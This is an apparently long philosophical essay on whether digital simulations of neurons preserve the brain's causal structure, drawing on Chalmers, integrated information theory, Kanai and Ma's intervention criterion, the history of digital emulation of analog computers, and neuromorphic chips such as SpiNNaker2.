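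Duplicating a computation in this sense requires more than performing it in the ordinary sense. A laptop that emulates a calculator still adds, even though its logic gates are arranged differently. Similarly, a laptop may still perform the computation of a circuit of neurons, even though it doesn't duplicate that computation, unless physical arrangement matters for neurons in a way that it doesn't for addition.

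## Does a detailed digital simulation keep the brain's causal structure?

A laptop running a model of neurons has no membranes or nerve fibres, so it can share a brain's causal structure only if we can describe that structure without mentioning them. David Chalmers offered such a description in the 1990s with the idea of *causal topology*, the pattern in which a system's parts affect one another, whatever the parts are made of and however the effects travel between them. An *organizational invariant* is a property that any system with the same causal topology must share. Digestion is not one, because a system could copy the pattern of interactions in a stomach without breaking down any food.

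Chalmers claims that a digital computer can have the causal topology of a brain, and that any system with the same causal topology as a conscious brain would have the same conscious experience. Someone who thinks that experience depends on the chemistry of neurons can accept the first claim and reject the second. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a kind of causal structure. Its defenders agree with Chalmers that a silicon brain could be conscious, but deny that a simulation on an ordinary computer has the right structure.

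### States with many parts

In *On Implementing a Computation* (1994), Chalmers used a *combinatorial-state automaton*, whose state is a list of items. Its rules specify how each item in the next list depends on the current list and the input. An ordinary finite automaton has a single state at a time rather than a list, and its rules specify only which state follows which. As in Chalmers's reply about rocks, a physical system implements a combinatorial-state automaton only if it has a separate part for each item and the parts affect one another as the rules require, for every combination of states and inputs.

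Kanai and Ma describe a system simple enough to serve as an example. It has two parts, x and y, each with the value 0 or 1, and it receives an input, u, which is also 0 or 1. At each step:

- x takes the value that y had;
- y takes the value that x had if u is 0, and the opposite value if u is 1.

If both parts start at 0, one input pulse starts a 1 moving back and forth between them. A second pulse removes the 1 if it arrives while x is 1 and y is 0.

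The pair has four overall states, so a dial with four positions could go through the same sequence. If the dial also responded correctly to inputs, it would implement the ordinary automaton with those four states but not the combinatorial one, because no part of the dial corresponds to x alone.

For a brain, the list might have an item for each neuron, synapse or molecule. Chalmers thinks it has to be detailed enough to capture whatever the brain's behaviour depends on. A program that models spiking neurons has a region of memory for each item on its list, and in *The Conscious Mind* (1996) Chalmers argues that the voltages in these regions affect one another in the same pattern as the neurons do. These effects pass through a processor, but Chalmers's definition allows this because it restricts only how the parts depend on one another.

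Chalmers's view is more demanding than the functionalism of the 1960s, which identified a mental state with a position in a machine's table of rules. Ma and Kanai (2026) point out in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* that he also requires the causal relations among internal states to be the same. They think he needs a further principle for deciding which organization matters, since one system has different patterns at different levels of detail. For example, a laptop running a brain simulation has simulated neurons as its parts at one level and transistors at another.

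### Replacing neurons with chips

Chalmers uses a thought experiment to argue that experience depends on causal topology. Surgeons replace the neurons in someone's brain one at a time with chips that respond to incoming signals exactly as the neurons did. The person behaves normally throughout and keeps describing the same experiences. If experience depended on biology, it would have to fade or vanish along the way. Halfway through, the person might look at a red apple and have only a faint pink experience while sincerely insisting that the apple looked bright red. Chalmers finds it implausible that a rational and attentive person could be so wrong about their own experience.

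In another version, a switch lets the person alternate between a neural circuit and its silicon copy. If the two produced different experiences, the apple might look red with one and blue with the other, and the person would never notice the change.

*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, lists a short version of the replacement argument among the reasons to think computers could have subjective experience. The argument is not a proof, because Chalmers accepts that experience fading unnoticed is conceivable, though he thinks it very unlikely.

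Chirimuuta doubts that such chips are possible. According to *Duplicating the Brain*, she objects that a perfect input–output equivalent of a neuron would have to be nearly a duplicate of it. A neuron responds to hormones, drugs and temperature as well as to spikes, and it releases chemicals that can affect many nearby cells. A chip that did all this would need much of a neuron's chemistry. The thought experiment would then show, at most, that a near-duplicate of a conscious brain is conscious, which few people would dispute.

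The objection is strongest for the first replacements, when all of a chip's neighbours are neurons. A chip surrounded by other chips could send them any signal they can use, so a large block of chips would need the right chemistry only at its edges. But the argument proceeds one neuron at a time, so it has to include the early replacements. Chalmers could reply that a chip only has to match its neuron in the respects that affect what the person thinks, says and does. Whether an ordinary chip could do that depends on how much of a neuron's chemistry has such effects, which nobody knows.

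### One processor for every neuron

Even if the replacement argument succeeds, its conclusion is about a head containing billions of chips, all working at once. A laptop has only a few processors, which update the simulated neurons in turn. Chalmers needs a further step to extend the conclusion to the laptop, and he takes it in *The Conscious Mind* when replying to Searle's Chinese room.

Chalmers imagines replacing each neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain with a tiny demon that tracks the neuron's state and passes signals to other demons. Two neighbouring demons then merge into one that does both their jobs. The mergers continue until a single demon is rushing around the skull, reading and changing slips of paper that record the states of all the neurons. Chalmers argues that the slips still depend on one another as the neurons did, so the system keeps the brain's causal topology. He concludes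 that any experience of understanding Chinese belongs to the whole system, not to the demon.

A single processor that simulates a brain plays the same role as the last demon. Someone who rejects the mergers could therefore accept that a brain made of chips would be conscious but deny that a laptop simulation would be.

The fading argument seems to apply to the mergers too. If each merger leaves the person's behaviour unchanged, and experience disappears somewhere in the series, the person will again be badly wrong about their own experience. But each time two demons merge, the remaining one has to work twice as fast to keep up. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, so the last demon would have to do the work of 86 billion. If it worked only as fast as an ordinary demon, the person would take thousands of years to finish a sentence, so their behaviour would have changed. Chalmers can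 reply that the person would still behave normally in a world slowed down to match, as a simulated person in a simulated world would. That reply assumes that speed doesn't matter to experience.

The mergers also replace wires with data. In a brain made of chips, neuron 7 affects neuron 12 through a wire. In the laptop, the connection is an entry in a list, which the processor reads when neuron 7 fires. Chalmers can argue that the entry plays the same causal role as the wire, since deleting it stops neuron 7 from affecting neuron 12, just as cutting the wire would. His opponents can reply that the entry does nothing until the processor reads it, and that the processor would have followed any other list in the same way.

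### Four gates and 117 gates

Integrated information theory (IIT), which Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, supports Chalmers's opponents on this point. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* explains that the theory requires a system to be physically integrated, not just functionally.

The theory starts from the power of a system's parts, in their current state, to affect one another and to be affected. To measure how far a system forms a single whole, a researcher divides it into parts, cuts the causal links between them, and calculates how much of this power is lost. The system's *integrated information*, written φ, is the loss from the cut that removes the least. If some cut removes nothing, φ is zero and the system is *reducible*, meaning it is just a collection of smaller things.

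In the system with parts x and y, each part determines the other's next value. Cutting the link in either direction removes some of this dependence, so the pair is irreducible. If y affected x but x did not affect y, a cut from x to y would remove no dependence, and the pair would be reducible. A system in which influence runs only one way therefore cannot be a single whole, however complicated it is.

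Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, applied this measure to a system of four logic gates and to a simple universal computer of 117 gates that simulates its behaviour exactly. The four gates form a single irreducible whole, with a rich structure of causes and effects. The computer as a whole has a φ of zero. Some smaller groups of gates inside it, such as memory registers and the clock, have positive values, but their structures are trivial and would be the same whichever system the computer was simulating. *Only what exists can cause* (Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues, 2022) summarizes these results.

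A computer could be reducible. Its clock drives the registers, but in an ordinary design nothing in the registers affects the clock. Any group of gates that includes both can therefore be cut in the direction from the registers to the clock, where there is no influence. This doesn't depend on the program, so a better simulation of the brain wouldn't change it. Findlay and colleagues conclude that a computer might simulate the neurons in our brains without having our experience.

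The conclusion depends on several premises of the theory:

1. An experience is identical to a certain structure of causes and effects in a physical system.
2. Only an irreducible system can be the subject of an experience.
3. The system's basic units must themselves be irreducible within.
4. If irreducible systems overlap, only the one with the highest φ is conscious. The theory calls this *exclusion*, and applies it to levels of detail as well as to sets of parts.

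Because of the third premise, a defender of the laptop cannot simply treat each simulated neuron as a unit. The theory allows units larger than a logic gate if they are internally irreducible. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) claims that real neurons probably meet this condition and that the "virtual" neurons in a program do not. For example, a laptop might store a neuron's voltage in 32 memory cells. In ordinary memory, these cells affect one another only through the processor, so they do not form a whole by themselves.

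This premise may also count against some of Chalmers's chips. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) allows that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's would be conscious. But if each chip is an ordinary computer that calculates when to send a pulse, it may be as reducible as the 117-gate machine. In that case, the first replacement would remove a unit from the conscious whole, before anyone merged the chips.

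Kanai and Ma question the third and fourth premises. They think that treating hardware elements as a computer's units imposes an outsider's view, because the divisions that matter in the machine's own dynamics might not match those elements. They also leave open whether a system can be conscious at several levels of detail at once, which exclusion forbids. If it can, a simulation might have experience at the level of its simulated neurons, whether or not it has any at the level of its transistors. They admit they have not shown exclusion to be false.

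The comparison of 4 gates with 117 is calculated from IIT, so it gives reason to doubt that laptops could be conscious only if there are reasons to accept the theory. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) uses neuron replacement to argue against IIT, since the theory must allow a person's experience to disappear while their behaviour and their beliefs about that experience stay the same. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Giulio Tononi and Me*, objects that IIT counts a simple two-dimensional grid of elements as conscious but not a one-dimensional line of them. Tononi accepts and defends this consequence.

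The theory is also difficult to check on real brains. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, explains that researchers can apply the full mathematics only to very small networks, because the number of states and possible cuts grows exponentially. Even 117 two-state gates have about 1.7 × 10³⁵ possible states. If a large machine has a one-way link such as the clock's, researchers can tell that it is reducible without doing the full calculation, but they have no such shortcut for comparing a whole brain with a rival structure.

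However, someone who rejects IIT's account of consciousness can still accept what the comparison shows about causal structure. The four gates act on one another directly, while the computer produces the same results with parts that are connected quite differently. If causal structure means the pattern of direct physical connections, the simulation doesn't preserve it.

### What happens between the steps

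Tomer Fekete and Shimon Edelman reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *The (Lack of) Mental Life of Some Machines* (2012), which considers a digital computer simulating a network of neurons. They argued that if a machine's mental life depends on its formal structure, the machine itself must determine which structure it has, because whether it has experiences can't depend on an observer. They found that the computer matched the network only partially at best, and concluded that only analog systems that change continuously in time could be conscious.

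The simulation's memory matches the modelled network only at the end of each time step, because the processor updates neurons in sequence. When it has updated 600 of 1,000 neurons, its memory contains 600 new voltages and 400 old ones, a combination that need not correspond to any state of the network.

Even a system of two parts has this problem. The program can't give x the value of y and then calculate the new y, because it needs the old value of x, which will be gone. It has to copy x to a spare cell, copy y to x, and then use the spare cell to calculate y. If a technician changes x just after the program has made the spare copy, the change doesn't affect y, although it would in the modelled system.

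An observer probably doesn't decide which moments count, because the machine's own workings give a reason to look at the ends of steps. Kanai and Ma require a division of a machine's states to be *closed*, meaning that the present state and the input together determine the next state. At the end of a step, the stored values of x and y and the input determine the values at the end of the next step. Halfway through a step, the stored values and the input are not enough, because the result also depends on the spare cell and on which instruction comes next.

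This reply doesn't remove the intermediate states. It shows that the simulation has the network's structure only at some moments, while the neurons have it all the time. Fekete and Edelman think experience requires the structure to be present continuously. But half-updated memories aren't enough to support that conclusion, since a digital machine with a separate circuit for each neuron could update every neuron's state at once. Such a machine would still change in steps, but we would need a further argument for why steps matter when they are shorter than any time difference a neuron responds to.

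### Matching interventions

Chalmers's definition and IIT lead to different conclusions about the laptop partly because the definition is based on the dependences among the modelled variables, while IIT is based on the physical links among hardware elements. Kanai and Ma propose a criterion called *intrinsic causal-computational realization*, based on what would happen if someone interfered with a system's internal parts.

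To meet the criterion, a machine's states, inputs, possible interventions and possible measurements must each match the brain's one to one. Matching interventions in matching states must have matching effects, and measurements of both internal parts and behaviour must agree. The states must be real divisions in how each system works, not labels an observer has chosen. If the brain's organization includes a body or surroundings, the machine needs counterparts for those too.

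For the system with parts x and y, Kanai and Ma compare three machines with the same outputs. The first has a physical register for x and another for y, and overwrites both at each step. The second is an *unfolded* version, in which influence runs only forwards. It has a new pair of components for each step (x₀ and y₀, then x₁ and y₁, and so on), and each component is set once and keeps its value. The third is a lookup table that lists the correct output for every possible input history.

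Suppose that x and y both start at 1 and no input pulses arrive. Left alone, they stay at 1. A technician could set y to 0 for a moment, or hold it there:

| Intervention | Values of x from step 0 to step 5 | In the machine with registers | In the unfolded version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | – | – |
| y set to 0 at step 1 only | 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | Change the y register once | Change y₁ |
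| y held at 0 from step 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | Hold the y register | Hold y₁, y₂, y₃, y₄ and y₅ |

The first machine passes the test because a single lasting component corresponds to y throughout. The unfolded version fails because holding y at 0 requires the technician to hold a series of components, and nothing in the circuit makes that series a single part. The two machines also differ under IIT, because later components in the unfolded version never affect earlier ones, which makes the circuit reducible.

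The lookup table fails more badly. To cover every history of up to 20 inputs from one starting state, it needs about two million entries, but none of them stores y. A technician could change an entry, but that would only make the output wrong for one history. If engineers reorganized the table to store and update x and y, it could pass, but it would no longer be just a table of outputs.

In 2019, Adrien Doerig and colleagues also used the unfolded version to argue against theories like IIT. They pointed out that a network with loops and its unfolded version can behave identically. Since the two would also give the same reports about experience, no experiment that relies on reports could show that loops matter to consciousness. Kanai and Ma reply that the two systems are equivalent only in their inputs and outputs, and that experimenters can tell them apart by intervening on their internal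 parts.

That answers only part of the argument. Interventions can show that the two systems differ in structure, but not that the difference affects experience, because the reports would still be the same. Kanai and Ma leave open whether a lasting component like y matters, since that depends on the theory of consciousness. Their main result assumes that consciousness depends only on this kind of structure, and they stress that it follows almost immediately from the definitions.

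Kanai and Ma worked out the criterion only for deterministic systems that have finitely many states and change in discrete steps, whereas brains are noisy and seem to change continuously. Realistic systems also can't be expected to match exactly, so Kanai and Ma offer an approximate version. If two structures differ by less than ε, and experience changes by at most L times as much as structure does, then the experiences differ by less than Lε. But nobody has said how to measure either difference.

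The choice of measure would matter a great deal, because tiny errors can soon change a network's whole pattern of firing. It would be better to compare the probabilities of different responses than the exact responses, and Kanai and Ma's proposal allows this.

### What counts as a part?

Kanai and Ma call it a substantive question whether a laptop simulating a brain meets their criterion, and they do not claim that it does. The answer depends on which interventions count. If a technician may only change the stored values between steps, the laptop fits the criterion well, because changing the number for neuron 12 affects the simulated neurons that neuron 12 would affect, in the way the model requires. If the technician may interfere with any of the hardware, the laptop fits it poorly. A fault in the circuit that adds numbers could change how every simulated neuron responds, and no single part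 of the brain does the adding for every neuron.

The answer depends on whether a "part" can be a memory location that shares its processing circuits with other locations, or must be a separate physical component. Chalmers's definition allows memory locations. Each simulated neuron has its own region of memory, and the states of these regions depend on one another in the way the definition requires. IIT requires physical units that are internally irreducible, and a stored number is not such a unit.

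Some sharing is clearly harmless. Neurons share a blood supply, so a fall in the brain's oxygen level affects all of them, and a drug can change how billions of them respond at once. But the blood supply does not carry signals from one neuron to the next, while the laptop's processor carries out every interaction between simulated neurons. A defender of the laptop can reply that the processor is like a law of nature for the simulated network, since it applies the same rule everywhere and the stored values distinguish one neuron from another. That reply seems fair as an account of how the simulated neurons depend on one another. It is less convincing as an account of the machine's own causal structure, because the processor is a part of the machine in a way that a law of nature is not a part of a brain.

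It's also unclear how active a memory location has to be. Kanai and Ma require the parts that carry a system's structure to help produce its present state. They introduced this condition to handle a case Tim Maudlin described in 1989, in which a machine goes through one fixed run while spare machinery waits in case the input changes. The spare machinery makes the right counterfactuals true but does nothing during the run. A clock-driven simulation reads and rewrites every neuron's voltage at each step, so its memory locations seem active enough. An event-driven simulation may leave a neuron's record untouched until a signal arrives, whereas the corresponding neuron in a brain would be leaking charge the whole time.

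Anyone who requires parts to be separate components must also say how separate they need to be. Engineers could cut the number of neurons that share a processor from hundreds to 50, or to one, without changing the equations or the spikes. Chalmers's view implies that none of these changes affects the causal topology. On the view that each part needs its own circuits, the structure becomes more like the brain's as sharing decreases, but that alone doesn't determine how much sharing is too much. IIT offers a precise test of whether a group of circuits is reducible, but researchers can calculate the full structure only for machines far smaller than these.

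## What does the digital emulation of analog computers show?

Digital computers that imitated analog computers gradually replaced them. According to Care's *A Chronology of Analogue Computing*, the best-known mechanical analog computer, Vannevar Bush's differential analyser, dates from the early 1930s, and engineers kept using electronic analog computers well into the late 1970s. Philosophers disagree about whether neurons are analog, but the comparison is useful either way, because we know how both kinds of machine work and what people wanted from them.

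### Integrating with a wheel or a capacitor

Integrating a quantity means keeping a running total of it, as an odometer does when it turns speed into distance. The differential analyser did this with a small wheel standing upright on a large flat disc. As the disc turns, friction turns the wheel, which turns faster the further it is from the disc's centre. One turn of the disc turns a wheel of radius 1 centimetre twice if the wheel stands 2 centimetres from the centre, and three times if it stands 3 centimetres away. If a screw moves the wheel in or out while the disc is turning, the wheel's total rotation gives the integral. Sprague (1952), in *Fundamental Concepts of the Digital Differential Analyzer Method of Computation*, writes this as dz = K × Y × dx, where x is the disc's rotation, Y is the wheel's distance from the centre, z is the wheel's rotation and K is a constant.

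An electronic analog computer integrates using a capacitor and an amplifier. Charge flows into the capacitor at a rate set by the input voltage, so the output voltage tracks the running total of the input. The electronic integrator can integrate only over time, while a mechanical one can integrate over any variable that its disc's rotation can represent.

Neither device builds the integral out of smaller sums, which is why integration counts as a basic operation for an analog computer.

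### One equation on two machines

The equation y″ = −y describes a weight bouncing on a spring, where the pull towards the resting position grows in proportion to the distance from it. If the weight starts motionless at y = 1, the solution is y = cos t, so the weight moves between 1 and −1 and repeats its motion every 2π (about 6.28) seconds.

An engineer can solve the equation y″ = −y with two integrators and an inverter, which changes a voltage's sign. Electronic integrators also reverse the sign of what they integrate, so if the first integrator receives y″, it produces −y′, and the second turns −y′ into y. The inverter turns y into −y. Since −y equals y″, the engineer connects the inverter's output to the first integrator's input. They then set the second integrator's output to 10 volts, which represents 1, set the first's to zero, and start both. The second integrator's voltage falls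 to zero after 1.57 seconds, reaches −10 volts after 3.14 seconds, and then rises again.

The program is the pattern of connections. Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* that the machine doesn't fetch instructions from a memory and that all its parts work at once. Engineers can also make the integrators run faster. At a thousand times the speed, the same cycle takes 6.28 milliseconds.

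A digital program for the same equation stores one number for y and another, v, for y′. With forward Euler and a time step of 0.01, it repeats two sums:

new y = y + 0.01 × v

new v = v − 0.01 × y

From starting values of 1 and 0, the first step gives 1 and −0.01, and the second gives 0.9999 and −0.02. A full cycle takes about 628 steps.

In the true solution, y² + v² is always 1. In the program it grows, because for a step of length h

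(y + hv)² + (v − hy)² = (1 + h²)(y² + v²)

So each step multiplies y² + v² by 1.0001. Over a cycle, the swing grows by a factor of 1.0001³¹⁴, or about 1.032, so it doubles after 22 cycles. If we plot y against v, the true solution goes round a circle, but each step of the program follows a straight line that touches the circle and so ends slightly outside it.

Other methods do much better:

| Method | Step | Change in the swing per cycle |
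|---|---|---|
| Forward Euler | 0.01 | Grows by 3.2% |
| Forward Euler | 0.001 | Grows by 0.31% |
| Semi-implicit Euler | 0.01 | No lasting growth |
| Fourth-order Runge–Kutta | 0.1 | Shrinks by 0.00004% |

Semi-implicit Euler differs from forward Euler only in updating v first and using the new v to update y. Fourth-order Runge–Kutta estimates the rates of change four times per step and takes a weighted average. For this equation, a program could avoid all error except rounding by replacing y with y cos h + v sin h and v with v cos h − y sin h, and it would contain nothing that resembles an integrator.

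Real analog computers make errors too, because wheels slip and capacitors leak. King and Gelman, who used both kinds of machine at General Electric, reported in *Experience with Hybrid Computation* (1962) that analog results were almost always accurate to within 1% but seldom to better than 0.1%. A good program can therefore follow the equation more closely than the machine it replaces. This further weakens Maley's argument that the two differ because digital computers only approximate analog computations, since physical analog computers only approximate the solution too. A better reason for calling the two methods different is that the program's errors come from its steps and rounding and are the same on every run, while the analog computer's errors come from the physical behaviour of its parts and can drift.

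### Machines that imitated analog computers

People argued about whether digital machines would replace analog ones long before it happened. Care describes a late nineteenth-century exchange between Henry Babbage, whose father Charles had designed mechanical calculators, and Hele Shaw, an expert on mechanical integrators. Babbage predicted that reliable arithmetical machines would make all but the simplest integrating instruments obsolete. Shaw replied that continuous and discontinuous machines had "entirely different kinds of operation to perform", and said he couldn't see how trains of wheelwork could deal with continuously varying quantities. Arithmetical machines did eventually replace the integrators, as Babbage predicted, but they did so by integrating in small steps, so Shaw may still have been right that the operations were different.

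The first successful imitations copied the analog computer's integrators one by one. In 1949, engineers at Northrop Aircraft realised that binary adders could replace the integrators' wheels and discs, according to the Computer History Museum's *Analog Computing…On Digital Machines*. Sprague explains that each integrator in these *digital differential analysers* held two numbers, Y and R. Each incoming pulse added Y to R, and whenever R overflowed its register, the integrator sent out a pulse and kept the remainder.

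Suppose the register can hold the numbers 0 to 7 and Y is 3. Eight incoming pulses take R from 0 through 3, 6, 1, 4, 7, 2 and 5 and back to 0. R overflows three times, so the integrator sends out three pulses. If Y were 6, it would send out six. The rate of outgoing pulses is proportional to Y, just as the wheel's speed is proportional to its distance from the centre of the disc.

Engineers could use the same connection diagram for the digital machine as for the analog one. In some digital machines, such as TRICE, each integrator was a separate module that worked in parallel with the others. In cheaper ones, a single set of circuits processed all the pairs of numbers in turn. Sprague remarked that in the cheaper machines "an integrator, as such, does not really exist". There is the same doubt about whether simulated neurons exist as such when they share a processor.

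These machines are also hard to classify. Numbers inside an integrator are strings of binary digits, but the signals between integrators represent quantities by their pulse rate. Under Maley's definition, which allows analog representation in discrete steps, those signals seem to be analog. The museum describes the machines as digital computers that acted like analog ones, but it lists Northrop's prototype under "Analog computer" in its catalogue entry, *MADDIDA (Magnetic Drum Digital Differential Analyzer) (prototype)*.

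Other engineers imitated analog computers in software. Chu (1967), in *Digital Analog Simulation Techniques*, traces the idea to R. G. Selfridge, who simulated a differential analyser on an IBM 701 in 1955. Several languages followed in the 1960s, including DYSAC, MIDAS, PACTOLUS and MIMIC. Skiles and Hurley (1963), in *DYSAC*, describe a program that simulated a large electronic analog computer and took input that users could copy straight from a wiring diagram.

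In MIMIC, the equation y″ = −y needs only three main lines. One sets the second derivative to −X, where X stands for y, and the other two use INT to integrate it twice. The lines can come in any order, because the compiler sorts them so that the computer behaves as if all its parts were working in parallel. The processor still carries out one instruction at a time, and it integrates using a variable-step, fourth-order Runge–Kutta method.

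### Did the engineers think it was analog computation?

Most developers of programs that emulated analog computers seem to have thought of the emulation as digital computation that was convenient for people used to analog machines. HOPL's *PACTOLUS*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia of programming languages, includes extracts from several of their papers. One title from 1964 describes a language that "makes a digital computer feel like an analog computer". In another paper, the developers of MIDAS wrote that nearly all the earlier programs were meant to avoid the analog computer while borrowing its simple programming techniques.

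The MIDAS team at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base instead wanted to check results from their analog computers by having the same engineers solve the same problems digitally. Their engineers had become proficient with DAS, the forerunner of MIDAS, after about an hour of training.

This kind of check makes sense only if the two machines solve the same problem. It is more useful if they solve it by different means, since drift in a capacitor's voltage won't cause a matching error in a digital program. The team admitted that an engineer could make the same programming mistake on both machines, and that agreement between them did not show that the equations were a good model of the aircraft or missile. Even so, the practice suggests that the team regarded the digital result as a real solution rather than a description of what the analog computer would do. They had little reason to ask whether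 the two processes were the same computation, and the practice doesn't show how they would have answered.

### What the theorems equate

Mathematicians have compared the computational power of the two kinds of machine. In 1941 Claude Shannon, who had operated the differential analyser, published a mathematical model of it, the *general purpose analog computer* (GPAC). It consists of units that supply constants, add, multiply and integrate. Shannon realised that its outputs are solutions of differential equations of the form y′ = p(y), where y may be a list of variables and p is made of polynomials. Ulmann and colleagues note that it took several decades, and several corrections, to make this claim precise. The oscillator's equations, y′ = v and v′ = −y, have this form, so a GPAC can generate sines and cosines.

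Rubel (1989), in *Digital simulation of analog computation and Church's thesis*, proved that a digital computer can compute the GPAC's analytic outputs (roughly, those that a power series can represent around each point), assuming the machine is deterministic. He stressed that the proof covered only this class of machines, and he left open whether a digital computer could simulate "extended" analog computers, such as those with delays. Neurons have delays, so his theorem doesn't apply to them directly, although neural simulators handle delays without difficulty in practice.

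Rubel's result concerns the digital emulation of analog computers. Whether the GPAC can in turn match a digital computer depends partly on how it must produce its output. Shannon's machine has to produce the value for time t at time t, while a digital computer may run for longer to get more digits. Under Shannon's rule, the GPAC cannot generate the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers. A digital computer can calculate the function's values, so the GPAC at first seemed weaker. Bournez, Graça and Pouly (2016), in *Computing with Polynomial Ordinary Differential Equations*, describe a fairer rule, in which the analog machine receives x as a starting value and one of its outputs settles towards f(x) as it runs. Under this rule, the GPAC can compute the gamma function too.

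In 2007, Bournez, Campagnolo, Graça and Hainry proved a general version of this result. If a function is defined on an interval with computable endpoints, a Turing machine can compute it to any accuracy if and only if a GPAC can compute it under the fairer rule.

The equivalence also holds for efficiency. *Polynomial Time Corresponds to Solutions of Polynomial Ordinary Differential Equations* (2016), by Bournez, Graça and Pouly, compares the number of steps a Turing machine takes with the length of the path traced by the analog machine's variables. Running time would be a poor measure for the analog machine, because engineers can speed up its integrators without changing the path. The oscillator traces a circle of length 2π in each cycle, whether this takes 6.28 seconds or 6.28 milliseconds. A Turing machine computes a function in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than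 some fixed power of the size of the problem. Under the theorem, it can do so if and only if a polynomial differential equation can compute the function along a path whose length is similarly limited.

Some idealised analog machines could compute functions that no Turing machine can. Cristopher Moore has described one that works on continuous states in continuous time. But it relies on highly unphysical assumptions, and he thinks physically realisable analog machines are probably no more powerful than digital ones. Ulmann and colleagues agree, and say the extra power disappears once the machine has to tolerate small disturbances.

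These results concern which functions a machine can compute, to a given accuracy and with what resources, but not how it computes them. Polynomial-time equivalence does not even distinguish a digital program that takes n steps from one that takes n³. The equivalence also works in both directions, since a polynomial differential equation can simulate a Turing machine. If a laptop performed analog computation whenever it simulated an analog computer, then a suitable set of integrators would perform digital computation whenever it simulated a laptop. Someone who thinks a computation is just a function from inputs to outputs can accept this, but anyone who thinks analog and digital computation are different kinds needs a finer standard than the theorems provide.

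### The same solution by a different computation

By such a standard, the two machines that solve y″ = −y perform different computations. The analog computer has two integrators that run continuously and constantly affect each other. The program multiplies and adds digits, and its sequence of states depends on the step size and method the programmer chooses, which correspond to nothing in the analog computer. Maley suggests in *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer* that the usual distinction between an algorithm and its physical implementation may not apply to analog computation.

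Time also plays a different role in the two machines. We can pause both, since analog computers have a "halt" mode in which the integrators hold their voltages so that the user can read them. But the engineer has to halt both integrators together. If the second stopped while the first kept running, the first would go on integrating a voltage that should have changed, and the solution would be wrong. The digital program, like a laptop's model of neurons, can stop between any two calculations without affecting the result. So the analog computer depends on the relative timing of its physical processes, as a circuit of spiking neurons does, even though its overall speed can vary.

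The digital computer does, however, solve the equation. Neither machine contains a weight on a spring, so both only simulate the spring. But cos t is the solution of y″ = −y whether its values are read from a voltmeter or a printout. Unlike a program that simulates a storm, which produces no rain, a program that finds these values does what the engineer wanted from the analog computer.

King and Gelman connected a digital computer to an analog one and divided the simulation of a missile between them. The analog computer simulated the control system, and the digital one calculated the trajectory. They exchanged results in every digital computing cycle through converters that turned numbers into voltages and voltages into numbers. Engineers could choose which machine did each part of the work because each could use the other's solutions.

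Speed sometimes limited digital emulation. In one simulation, the digital model of a missile was too complex to run in real time, so the engineers generated its results in advance and used a second program to feed them to the analog computer at the right rate. A correct solution may be useless to a control system if it arrives late. This is a difference in performance, which a faster digital computer can remove without computing in an analog way.

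A laptop that models the circuit an animal uses to locate sounds might correctly work out where a sound came from without performing the same computation as the neurons. It would then be solving the problem, not only describing a solution, but its success would not show that it computes as neurons do.

### Who decides what counts as an error?

The comparison with neurons is weaker in one important respect, because an engineer builds or wires an analog computer for a task, and the task determines what counts as success. We know that forward Euler's extra 3.2% is an error because the engineer wanted to solve y″ = −y, and the true solution's swing doesn't grow. The task also determines how much error is acceptable. King and Gelman point out that 1% accuracy will be excellent for some problems, and that calculating a control system's stability limits to one part in a million would be pointless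 if its inputs vary by much more than that.

Nobody wrote down an equation for a circuit of neurons to solve, so if a program's output differs from the activity of real neurons, we can say that the program is a poor model of them, but not whether the difference matters to what they compute. For example, when charge leaks from the capacitor in an analog integrator, it spoils the running total, and engineers try to prevent it. Charge also leaks through a neuron's membrane, but there the leak may be useful, because it makes the neuron respond more strongly to signals that arrive close together. To tell whether a leak is a flaw or useful, we need to know what the circuit does for the animal as well as the physics of leaking charge.

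Piccinini holds that biological functions can supply the missing standard. They probably do in simple cases, such as the moth's escape from bats. Researchers know much less about the tasks that most cortical circuits perform. They can measure how far a digital model departs from the tissue, but they often can't say which departures an engineer would call errors.

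## Does neuromorphic hardware carry out spiking computation?

In 1991 Misha Mahowald and Rodney Douglas built an analog circuit that modelled a neuron, roughly as a pair of integrators models a weight on a spring. When they fed a current into this "silicon neuron", its voltage spiked in the same pattern as that of a neuron from the cortex. The engineer Carver Mead had introduced the word *neuromorphic* a year earlier for circuits modelled on the nervous system, and Brinz gives the silicon neuron as an example. The chip's voltages were roughly ten times as large as the cell's, but its spikes were physical changes in voltage rather than numbers that someone had to interpret as spikes.

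The word "neuromorphic" now also covers machines that have little in common with Mahowald and Douglas's circuit. Some of the largest are digital and store each neuron's voltage as a numeral, just as a laptop does. Whether Anderson and Piccinini are right that reproducing neural computation requires neuromorphic chips therefore depends on which chips they mean. For each machine, we have to ask what its spikes, voltages and synaptic weights physically are.

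### What the machines are made of

SpiNNaker2, a chip from Dresden and Manchester, contains 152 small general-purpose processors, each with its own memory. Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues (2026), in *The SpiNNaker2 chip*, report that one chip can simulate more than 150,000 spiking neurons in steps of 1 millisecond, or about a thousand neurons per processor. A timer wakes the processors at the start of each step. Each processor goes through the spikes that arrived during the previous step, looks up which of its neurons they affect and adds the synaptic weights to those neurons' inputs. It then updates its neurons one after another using forward Euler. If a neuron reaches its threshold, the processor sends a 40-bit packet, 32 bits of which identify the neuron, and a router copies the packet to every processor that needs it. *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks*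 (2024) describes plans for a full-scale machine with 70,000 of these chips.

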